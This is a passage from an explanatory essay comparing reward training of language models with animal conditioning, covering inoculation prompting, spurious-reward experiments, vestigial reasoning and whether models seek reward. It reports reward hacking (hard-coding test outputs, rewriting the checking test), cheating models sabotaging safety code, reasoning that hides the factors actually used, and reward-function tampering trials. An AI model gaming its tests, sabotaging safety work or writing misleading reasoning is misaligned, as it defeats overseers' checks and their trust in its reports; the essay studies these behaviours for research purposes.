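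Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with no added prompt. The bigger the change, the more closely a habit stayed tied to its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other. Animals also generalise more between similar situations, but for these models, similarity to the default situation, with no added prompt, seems especially important.

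The Nerdy prompt is quite distinctive, so from this finding alone we might expect fewer goblins elsewhere. But Zhao and colleagues found that habits a model learned under other prompts spread further if it had first been trained without an added prompt. Commercial models may well have had a lot of such earlier training.

### Permission to cheat

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of coding tasks it uses to train its Claude models. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that learned to cheat on these tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated settings. Zhao and colleagues report that the cheating could persist even when a prompt forbade it, but that describing it in the training prompt could reduce how far it spread.

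This rewording, called *inoculation prompting*, changes the prompt but not the response or the reward. Normally, the prompt is a request for a working program, and the reward strengthens a cheat. The new prompt is an instruction to pass the tests by any means, and the same cheat earns the same reward. The model can then learn to cheat when asked to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as learning a different association between prompts and behaviour, as Skinner might have.

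In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to imitate answers to maths questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model then answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that line, but often still in capitals. When the line was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

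Their explanation closely resembles Kamin's account of blocking, in which a rat learns little from a shock it already expects. Here, the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the Spanish answers aren't surprising and have little effect on what the model does without the instruction. The instruction has to be relevant for this to work. In coding experiments that also used imitation, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than instructions to cheat.

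The evidence from reward training is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on programming problems with a grader that accepted any test function the model wrote if it ran without an error. They then measured cheating under different prompts.

| Training | Cheating with the usual training prompt | With no added prompt | With a prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
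| Ordinary reward training | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| Reward training with a prompt that encouraged cheating | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary reward training, plus a penalty for changing how the model answers with no added prompt | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

After ordinary training, the model cheated about as often when the prompt forbade it as when it didn't, so the prompt barely controlled the cheating. Encouraging cheating during training helped only somewhat, and results varied a lot between runs. The penalty in the last row worked far better. It works roughly as Skinner's trials in the dark did, by training in the situation where the response should not appear, but it holds the old behaviour in place instead of withholding a reward.

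In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, a model that had instructions to cheat during reward training almost never cheated after the researchers removed the instructions. Nobody has established why the two experiments differ. Real performance suffered in both, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment the model solved no more problems than it had before training. One possible reason is that when every completion in a group cheats successfully, they all earn the same reward, so the group gives GRPO no signal about how to solve the problem.

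A cheat that depends on its training prompt can also reappear without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that harmless prompts resembling the training prompt can bring out the unwanted behaviour, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the similar prompt means the opposite of the original. Thorndike's cats made a similar mistake when they climbed as readily for "To-day is Tuesday" as for an announcement of food.

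### Why the habits don't fade

A rat trained to press a lever for food eventually stops pressing when the food stops. A released chatbot normally gets no rewards either, but its habits don't weaken because its weights stay fixed. If it mentions a goblin in one answer in a hundred, it will mention one just as often after a billion unrewarded answers.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction changes the antecedent but not the habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. Similarly, a user's complaint becomes part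 of the text that the model continues, so the goblins may disappear for the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation starts with the same weights.

Even if training continued, the absence of reward might not produce extinction. Suppose a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time because that answer used to earn a reward of 1, and the grader now returns 0 for everything. With GRPO, every completion in a group then earns the same reward, so the rewards don't change the model.

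REINFORCE with a running-average baseline still close to 1 does change the weights, but the changes tend to cancel. With a single weight, Williams's formula lowers the weight by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 each time the model gives its usual answer, and raises it by an amount proportional to 0.9 each time the model gives a different one. The model gives its usual answer nine times as often, so on average the weight does not change.

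A policy-gradient learner therefore has no general tendency to give up a response when rewards stop. Another response has to earn more reward. This differs from the animal laboratory, where extinction is one of the most familiar effects. A rat saves effort when it stops pressing, and Bush and Mosteller's model has a term for this, but a language model incurs no penalty for a goblin unless the developer adds one.

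The neuroscientist was worried that *good* behaviour would fade after release, as a puppy starts jumping up at people again when nobody enforces its training. The neuroscientist originally gave this advice on the assumption that chatbots keep learning from their users, and moved it to the end of the list after finding out that they usually don't.

### Tool results and Sutton's objection

A model that uses tools receives some results of its output before the grader scores it. Suppose a coding model edits a program and runs the tests, and the tool returns "3 tests failed". The model edits another line, runs the tests again and gets "all tests passed". Each result is a consequence of the edit before it. The first result is also an antecedent of the second edit, because it is part of the text from which the model generates that edit. Skinner's chains of responses had the same structure.

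In those chains, however, each signal also *reinforced* the response that produced it. With GRPO and a single reward at the end, "all tests passed" guides what the model writes next but doesn't strengthen the edit that produced it, because only the final reward changes the weights. PPO comes closer to conditioned reinforcement, because its critic may predict more reward once the tests pass, which can make the successful edit more likely in future.

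Tool use partly answers an objection that Richard Sutton raised in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton argued that language models imitate what people say and have no goal of their own, and that in ordinary use they get no feedback on what they should have said. He added that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, not from examples of correct behaviour.

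Patel pointed out that developers can give models the goal of solving difficult maths problems. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics was a special case, because an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do. His objection is strong against pretraining, where the text is the same whatever the model does. It is weaker against reward training, where a grader checks answers the model has produced itself. A coding agent also finds out what its edits do by trying them, though its environment is much narrower than a squirrel's.

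Above all, Sutton wants an agent to keep learning from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Patel suggested that a model already adapts when it notices a mistake partway through a problem, but Sutton wanted unexpected events to have a lasting effect on it. A released coding agent can read an error message and correct its next edit, yet it is just as likely to make the same mistake in the next conversation. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. If such agents succeed, their unrewarded habits could fade after release, and the neuroscientist's worry about the puppy would apply to them.

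## 2022–2026: Credit assignment over whole completions, and superstitious learning

When a model writes a 500-token solution and the checker returns 1, the reward doesn't show which tokens earned it. GRPO gives all 500 the same advantage, though some may have done nothing for the answer and some may be mistakes. Reward training could therefore, in principle, produce superstitious learning, leaving a model with many habits that merely accompanied a reward.

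### A wrong step and a right answer

Suppose the prompt asks for 16/64 in its simplest form. The model writes that both numbers contain a 6, strikes out the sixes, and answers 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. If the other three completions in the group are wrong, every token of this one gets an advantage of 1.73, including the tokens that strike out the sixes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that under GRPO a token's advantage doesn't depend on its position. The first token of a very long completion gets as much credit as the last. Thorndike, by contrast, thought that a cat would almost certainly never learn to turn a button if the door opened 500 seconds later.

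GRPO relies on training on many problems to correct this. Striking out shared digits gives the right answer for 16/64, but it wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4 and 13/39 into 1/9. Across many fractions, answers that use the trick will usually score below their group's average, so training makes the trick less likely.

Repetition also averages out the credit given to tokens that make no difference. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so that each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. An idle phrase such as "let me see" should appear equally often in both. Over 100 answers that contain it, the advantages add up to zero on average, though chance will typically leave a total of about 10 in one direction or the other. For a useful step that leads to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, the total over 100 answers averages 60 − 40 = 20. Over 10,000 answers, the typical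 total from chance grows to about 100, while the useful step's average total grows to 2,000.

With enough samples, training reliably makes useful steps more common. But updates to the probability of a phrase that doesn't affect the reward cancel only on average. If the phrase becomes more common because it happened to appear in a run of high-reward samples, the rewards won't systematically make it rarer again.

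### Superstition from the rule itself

The reward–inaction rule shows how far luck can take a learner. If a reward comes on every trial whatever the learner does, *r* is always 1 and the rule becomes

*Δp = ρ(y − p)*

Let *p* be 0.2 and *ρ* be 0.1. If the learner acts, *p* rises to 0.28, and if it doesn't, *p* falls to 0.18. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.2. The expected value of *p* therefore never changes.

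Each learner's *p* still wanders until it reaches 0 or 1, as in the earlier example of two equally rewarded buttons. The average over many learners must remain 0.2, so the probability of ending at 1 is 0.2. In general, it equals the starting value of *p*. Out of 1,000 identical learners, about 200 will therefore acquire a fixed ritual that has no effect on the reward. Skinner thought almost exactly this had happened to his pigeons, though later experimenters saw pigeons do something else.

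A baseline prevents this once it equals the reward. GRPO prevents it from the start of training, because it makes no update when every completion in a group earns the same reward. Rewards that don't depend on the completion can therefore cause superstitious learning in GRPO only if they vary within a group.

If a coin flip decides each reward, the expected push on every token is still zero, but the individual pushes aren't. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified model that chooses between two options, with small steps and no clipping. Random rewards tend to make the choice more lopsided until one option's probability reaches about 82 per cent, and more even above that. So in this model, unlike under the reward–inaction rule, random rewards don't reliably lead the learner to choose the same option every time.

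### Rewards decided by a coin

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on real language models in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, and replaced the usual reward with increasingly bad ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
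|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent of the time, instead of half the time, also eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points. With no rewards, the model didn't change, as the arithmetic of GRPO implies.

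GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so random rewards strengthen some answers and weaken others by chance. Most answers of both kinds are right, so random rewards can't help just because they strengthen mostly right answers.

This experiment is close to the function test's shuffled-grades control, in which the improvement should disappear. Here about three-quarters of it remained, so for this model and set of problems, most of the gain did not come from operant conditioning.

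The result doesn't hold for every model. When Shao and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo models with the same rewards, the spurious ones mostly left scores flat or lowered them. It also depends on the problems. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

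### Clipping, habits or memory

Shao and colleagues investigated whether the gain came from the clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO. If a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its value when the model wrote it, clipping removes the upward push from lucky completions but leaves the downward push from unlucky ones, so on average the probability falls back. Below 0.8 times, the reverse happens.

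A token that starts with a probability of 2 per cent reaches the upper clipping limit at 2.4 per cent. For a token that starts at 85 per cent, the limit would be 102 per cent, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can raise this token's probability but never hold it down. Over many steps, the model should produce more of the tokens it already produced most often, regardless of the rewards.

Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers. It could not run the code, and often invented an output. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. After training, 95.6 per cent of answers contained code. Llama had no such habit for training to amplify. One of the OLMo models wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but did worse with code than without it.

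Shao and colleagues also changed how models used Python by making them begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training, but lowered a Llama model's from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. When they rewarded boxed answers only if these contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers raised MATH-500 scores as much with this restriction as without it.

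Code can't explain the whole gain. Multiplying the rise in code use, from 65 to 95.6 per cent, by the 33-point difference in accuracy gives about 10 points, or half the gain, assuming that the problems on which the model switched to code were typical. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, although Llama almost never wrote code for them.

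Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Given only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. Llama's figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On problems published after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

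Wu and colleagues then generated new five-step and ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. The Qwen model passed the function test on these problems. Accurate rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made its training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gain, because the new problems differ from the old ones in other ways. They are long calculations with awkward decimals, where writing code without running it may help little, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's layers and claims to find some that switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training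 and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to show.

Chen and colleagues doubt both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, though a few of their unclipped runs did well by chance. Chen and colleagues also got gains from random rewards with a Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy in one unclipped run rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps, then collapsed. They take these gains as evidence against the memory explanation, but they also say that the models from which this Llama model was derived had been exposed to MATH-500, so it is a poor test.

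Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to strong models. If 8 of 16 completions are right, random rewards make the right ones lose an expected 4 units of advantage, compared with 1.75 if 14 are right. That may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. In each case the expected loss equals everything the right completions would have gained from accurate rewards, so their average advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues also cite a finding by Oertell and colleagues that random rewards don't reliably improve reasoning.

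The result looks less mysterious because changing the prompt alone can raise the score almost as much. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 per cent on the same test with its standard prompt, but 69.0 per cent when given only the question. Training with random rewards took the model to about 71. Shao and colleagues' blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4 per cent improvement from an irrelevant prompt. Random rewards probably brought out something the model could already do, though researchers still dispute how. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

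It would be a mistake to call this Skinner's superstition, in which accidental pairing picks out an arbitrary and useless act. The Qwen model instead did more of what it already did in most of its answers, and this helped. If clipping is responsible, the direction of the change came from the update rule and not from accidental pairings with reward. The unclipped runs that rose or fell by chance are more like Skinner's account. (The goblins aren't an example either, because the reward for the Nerdy style really did favour answers that mentioned them.)

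### Vestigial reasoning

A better candidate for superstition is reasoning that a model writes before its answer but doesn't use. Some AI safety researchers call this *vestigial reasoning*, after organs that have lost their function. At first, writing out the reasoning helps the model reach the right answer, but later the model learns to get the answer directly from the prompt. The reasoning then no longer affects the reward, so training doesn't push the model to stop writing it.

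In one informal experiment, a model learned from rewards to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. When the researcher made the trained model answer without reasoning first, it gave mostly the same answers.

During training, the program picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, much as an experimenter assigns patients to treatments at random. If two tokens follow the same text and one leads to more reward on average, the choice of token must have caused the difference. So it goes too far to argue, as some people do, that training strengthens any reasoning that correlates with reward, even if it doesn't cause it. Useless tokens can still become more likely through luck in a limited sample, or because they share weights with useful ones.

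Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only applicants who are losing money. A model that mentions income will usually favour applicants with high incomes and get no reward. Answers that never mention income do better, so the model learns to leave it out. It may then use income in its decisions without writing the word. The omission would mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to learn how the model decided, but it isn't superstitious, because it did bring more reward.

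Critics expect that rewarding only correct answers will eliminate most useless text. They suspect that the striking examples of such text come from models used in situations unlike their training, or from training that also punished certain thoughts. A penalty for length would probably remove useless text, but some researchers worry that it would also teach models to compress their reasoning until people can't read it.

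Both sides can find support in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), which trained a model to find the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. When only the answer earned a reward, the model's responses quickly became shorter. When format earned a reward as well, they stayed about as long as before training, and the share containing Python code rose from 35.1 to 100 per cent. The model didn't work through the code to get its answer, and it was about as accurate as the model rewarded only for its answers. The code therefore did little to produce the answers, although the reward for format may have encouraged the model to write it.

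The difficulty of the task also seems to matter, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to keep using them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Reward training lowered this measure on some tasks but raised it from 0.23 to 0.51 on the hardest level of a set of maths problems, where accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent.

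### Why wrong answers get longer

DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer responses as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the increase came from the way GRPO divides each completion's contribution by its length.

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. A model that often fails may learn to ramble, even though it was never rewarded for rambling.

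Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and the model reasoned as well as it did with the original GRPO. They also found that DeepSeek's base model wrote words like "Aha" and "wait" before any reward training, and that R1-Zero wasn't necessarily more accurate when it reflected in this way.

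*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the part about wrong answers. An imitation method adapted to learn from both right and wrong answers produced longer text than one that learned only from right ones. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole completions instead of single tokens, and proposes a correction.

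This bias resembles superstition in that it encourages something that doesn't help. But it doesn't depend on luck, so more samples won't remove it.

### Giving each step its own credit

Dr. GRPO corrects for length but still gives every token of a completion the same advantage. Assigning credit more precisely requires estimating what each part contributed. PPO's critic is supposed to do this, but *VinePPO* (2024) finds that the critic is often inaccurate and doesn't distinguish promising steps from unproductive ones. This may be why methods without a critic do just as well as PPO.

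VinePPO instead stops partway through a solution and lets the model finish it several times. If two of eight attempts succeed, that point in the solution has a value of 0.25. If six of eight succeed after the next step, the value rises to 0.75 and the step gets an advantage of 0.5. A phrase like "let me see" should leave the value unchanged, so its advantage should be about zero. In experiments, VinePPO consistently beat both PPO and methods that give the whole completion one score. It needs many extra samples, though, and with only eight attempts the estimates are rough.

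VinePPO also wouldn't catch the mistake with 16/64, because it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. Once the model has struck out the sixes, it will nearly always finish with 1/4, so the value goes up and the false step gets a lot of credit.

With *step-level rewards*, also called process rewards, a grader scores the validity of each step. It could give a 0 for striking out the sixes even though the answer is right. Such a grader is hard to find. A program can easily check that an answer is 1/4, but judging an argument usually takes a person or another model, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

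Another approach is to update only some of the tokens. Most tokens are nearly certain, as when a model completes a word, so there is little to learn from them. Shenzhi Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that restricting updates to the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain did not make training less effective. This leaves out a lot of idle text, but the remaining tokens still share one score. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* instead adds to the reward its measure of whether the reasoning matters. This targets vestigial reasoning, but an influential step can still be wrong.

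### Reasoning as a chain of conditioned reinforcers

In *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory*, the behaviour analysts Schlinger, Blakely and Xiang argue that people solve problems through a series of verbal responses, spoken or silent. For example, suppose a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. A person asked how many blue golf balls there are first works out that there are 8 golf balls. That result is a conditioned reinforcer for the step before it and a discriminative stimulus for the next one. They think reasoning models replicate this process.

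Half of the comparison works well, as it did for tool results. "There are 8 golf balls" guides the model's next step, as a discriminative stimulus would.

The other half depends on how the developer trains the model. If reaching "8 golf balls" reinforces the step that produced it, that step should become more likely even when the model later makes a mistake and answers 5. Under GRPO, the wrong final answer instead makes every step less likely, including the good one. Schlinger and colleagues describe how a reward at the end strengthens every step, including faulty ones, but there the final reward acts on all the steps at once, rather than each link in a chain reinforcing the one before.

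Their account fits VinePPO much better. In VinePPO, a step that raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75 gets credit even if that attempt later fails, which is how a conditioned reinforcer should work. Step-level rewards are a looser match, because an outside grader reinforces each step, as when a teacher ticks every line of a pupil's working.

Schlinger and colleagues say that marking every step is the most effective method for both people and computers. They give no comparison, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to solve difficult problems without marking its steps. They also say that AI researchers arrived at these methods without reference to behavioural theory. But the idea that a valuable state can stand in for a reward came into machine learning largely through Sutton and Barto, who were modelling conditioning at the time.

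## 2022–2026: Is the reward a reinforcer for the model?

Schlinger and colleagues call the steps of a model's reasoning conditioned reinforcers, which assumes that the final reward is already a reinforcer. To check whether a pellet is a reinforcer for a rat, psychologists can see whether it strengthens the behaviour it follows, or look for some sign, before any training, that the rat will work for it. A numerical reward easily passes the first check, but the second is hard even to carry out.

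### Two criteria for a reinforcer

With REINFORCE, a small enough step makes an answer more likely whenever it earned more than the baseline. Judged by its effect, a positive advantage is therefore a reinforcer almost by construction, but the reward itself may not be. Suppose a grader gives partial credit and an answer earns 0.5. If the other three answers in its group earn 0.1 each, the group average is 0.2, and training makes the answer more likely. If they earn 0.9 each, the average is 0.8, and training makes the same answer less likely. In Timberlake and Allison's theory, the same arithmetic task could likewise reinforce or punish a child's colouring, depending on the schedule.

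A positive advantage also meets Meehl's requirement that a reinforcer strengthen many different responses. It strengthens a proof, a poem or a string of nonsense, and there is no equivalent of the hungry cat that eats the liver it is supposed to carry.

The second criterion is hard to apply to a language model. Thorndike could watch a cat walk over to some fish, and Premack could count how often a child played pinball when free to do so. Outside training, a model gets no grades and has no way of getting any, so an experimenter can't measure how often it earns 1s when free to do so. The experimenter could offer it a button marked "reward", but the model would then be responding to a word in its prompt.

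Ordinary fine-tuning also has no counterpart to hunger. *Machine Psychology* adds a fourth term to Skinner's contingency, the *establishing operation*, which changes how well a consequence works as a reinforcer. Depriving a rat of water, for example, is an establishing operation for water. A running-average baseline reflects surprise rather than deprivation, even though a long run of 0s lowers the baseline and gives the next 1 more effect. A rat that has eaten its fill may be very surprised by a pellet and still not eat it. Hunger also changes a rat's behavior immediately, whereas the baseline affects only the next change in the weights.

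The closest thing to satiation is a proposal in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Developers would give a model a motive to score well, then guarantee it the maximum score after release as long as it does nothing dangerous. If the model believes the guarantee, the motive should stop affecting its behaviour, much as a well-fed rat stops pressing a lever for food. Developers would have to create this motive deliberately, so the proposal doesn't show that reward training produces anything like an appetite.

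Critics of the law of effect called it circular because psychologists could identify a reinforcer only by watching behaviour increase. Programmers training a language model can work out in advance which answers the next step will strengthen, using the rewards, the baseline and the update rule. This removes the circularity, but only because the programmers chose an update rule that makes the law true.

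Much is still unknown about how far the effect spreads. Nobody could have predicted from the update rule that rewarding a nerdy style would make the model mention goblins in other conversations. *Machine Psychology* also distinguishes between the procedure a researcher arranges, its effect on behaviour, and the mechanism. The Qwen model that improved with random rewards went through the procedure of reward training, but those rewards didn't reinforce right answers.

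### Reward that nobody receives

A reinforcer, meaning something that strengthens behaviour, might not be something the model wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that models trained by methods such as REINFORCE and PPO probably won't come to care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

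Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was guiding the robot at the time, which was probably something about rubbish and bins. Later, the robot works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, because its training has never strengthened acting for the sake of the button. If the robot cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to avoid pressing it, since doing so would tend to turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is.

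Turner disputes the common objection that training must produce something that seeks reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, Turner argues, but people don't spend their lives trying to have as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. If the robot is rewarded only when rubbish goes in the bin, training selects just as strongly for binning rubbish.

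Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward if the learner tries everything. Turner points out that a real agent won't. For example, a person can avoid a cocaine addiction by never taking the drug.

Ringer (2022) makes a similar case more simply in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. The model only produces answers. A separate program scores them and changes the weights, and the model never sees the score. People often compare reward training to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, but Ringer compares it to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do, and killing the rest. This eventually produces dogs that sit on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

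The comparison with dog breeding correctly shows that the model doesn't receive the reward as a dog receives a biscuit, but it misleads about how training works. A breeder chooses among animals that already differ, whereas fine-tuning changes the same network that gave the answers, which is closer to Thorndike's "stamping in". A reader commenting on Ringer's essay points out another limit. Training changes the weights gradually, so it may never reach a model that would earn a high reward if models with nearby weights earn little.

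Ringer's best example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the left, the agent ignored it and went right. The reward had strengthened "go right" as much as "go to the coin", because both led to the coin in training. Knowing what earned the reward is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will pursue, if it pursues anything.

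In both essays, reward has almost exactly the role that fish had in Thorndike's theory. The evidence that Thorndike was wrong about animals doesn't count against Turner and Ringer, because they are describing an algorithm that anyone can inspect. But the algorithm shows only that a model *needn't* represent reward, and training could still produce one that does.

Turner concedes that people are a difficult case for his argument. He thinks most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward, but as a weaker, secondary value.

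### Models that know about graders

A language model is trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and the training of language models, so it could choose answers by predicting what the grader will accept, even though it never sees a grade. Turner's critics argue that training should favour a model that does this. Suppose that for 5 of 100 programming tasks, a faulty grader rejects the honest solution but accepts a fake one that just prints the expected output. A model that tries to do the tasks properly gets 95 rewards, while one that tries to satisfy the grader gets 100 by faking those 5.

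This is a good argument that there is pressure towards modelling the grader, but it doesn't show how much. A model can learn to print the expected output as a trick that works on certain tasks, without modelling the grader at all. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect a more general aim, such as getting a high reward. Training may strengthen an aim like this on every task, whereas each trick is useful on only a few.

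Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent would learn about reward too late in training for it to become a main goal. A language model already has the concept of reward when reward training begins, so thoughts about reward could be among the first things that training strengthens. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reward training to produce one by itself.

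The evidence from recent models is hard to interpret. By 2025, models often cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test outputs, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted a high reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward for its own sake. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

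In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model in stages towards rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's view, although a model might also avoid tampering because previous training taught it that tampering is wrong.

Habit would explain the behaviour of the *Countdown-Code* model just as well as a desire for reward would. The model cheated on 96 per cent of its number puzzles, usually by rewriting the test that was supposed to check its answer. This makes it look more like a reward optimizer, but rewriting the test was also the behaviour that had earned it rewards.

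### How to devalue a model's reward

Adams and Dickinson faced the same ambiguity with rats, and settled it by giving the rats an aversion to the food and then testing them without it. A similar test for a language model needs an outcome that appears in the model's input, because researchers cannot devalue a reward number that the model never receives as input.

Suppose a model plays a text game in which the red box contains a silver coin and the green box a gold one. The grader rewards the model equally for opening either box, and the model learns to open both. Researchers then train one copy of the model on ordinary text that never mentions the game or the boxes, and from this text it learns that silver coins are counterfeit. A second copy learns the same about gold coins. Both copies then play again with their weights fixed, and the game no longer shows what is in the boxes.

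If the first copy opens the red box less often than the second, the model must have learned which coin was in which box and must be using what it now believes about coins. If it has only acquired tendencies to open boxes, the two copies should choose alike. Comparing the copies matters because any further training might disturb the model's behaviour in the game, just as any illness might make a rat less active.

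A capable model could well pass this test, but passing would show that it pursues coins, not that it pursues reward. To test for the latter, researchers would have to devalue the reward itself. They might train a model that cheats on programming tests on documents which state that its developers now ignore the scores on one type of task. A model that cheats in order to score well should then cheat less on that type than on others, while a model with a mere habit of cheating should carry on as before. (The documents would have to avoid criticising cheating, since the model might otherwise just be doing as it was told.)

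With rats, one test is enough because the pellet that the rat perceives and may want also causes the learning. In fine-tuning, the two are separate. The model sees an outcome such as a coin and may pursue it, but the grade causes the learning.

### Where the learner ends

Ringer's claim that the model never gets the reward depends on treating the model as the network alone. We could instead define the learner as the network together with the program that updates it, which makes the reward one of the learner's inputs. This definition is reasonable because whatever changes a rat's synapses is also in its brain, and we count it as part of the rat.

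The functional definition of learning allows either boundary. According to *Machine Psychology*, De Houwer and Hughes treat a system as a set of states that an observer picks out to describe how something changes. Other definitions are stricter. Burgos (2018), in *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?*, finds that behavioural definitions of learning tend to cover only living organisms, though he wants one that includes machines.

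Counting the updating program as part of the learner makes fine-tuning look more like operant conditioning, because the learner then receives the consequence of what it did. It does less to help fine-tuning pass the role test, because this larger learner can receive reward without any part of it wanting it. A hungry rat will look for another route to the food if the lever jams, whereas the updating program calculates a change from whatever number it is given and does nothing to get a bigger one.

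The wider boundary also fits only during training. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that if an agent's training stops, the process that shaped its behaviour can be separated from the behaviour. In people, who keep learning, both happen at once. When a company releases a model with fixed weights, users get the model without the training process, which was the other half of the larger learner.

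The grade may correspond to the reward signal inside a rat's brain rather than to the pellet. In Turner's example of someone eating pizza, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, and that reward strengthens the decisions that led to the pizza. On this view, the model's equivalent of the pellet is something it can read, such as "all tests passed". A model that answers a question and is graded afterwards gets the signal without any pellet. Ringer is then right that the model never sees its reward, but a rat doesn't see its own dopamine either, so the two differ less sharply than the story about the biscuit suggests.

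### Rewards that the model can read

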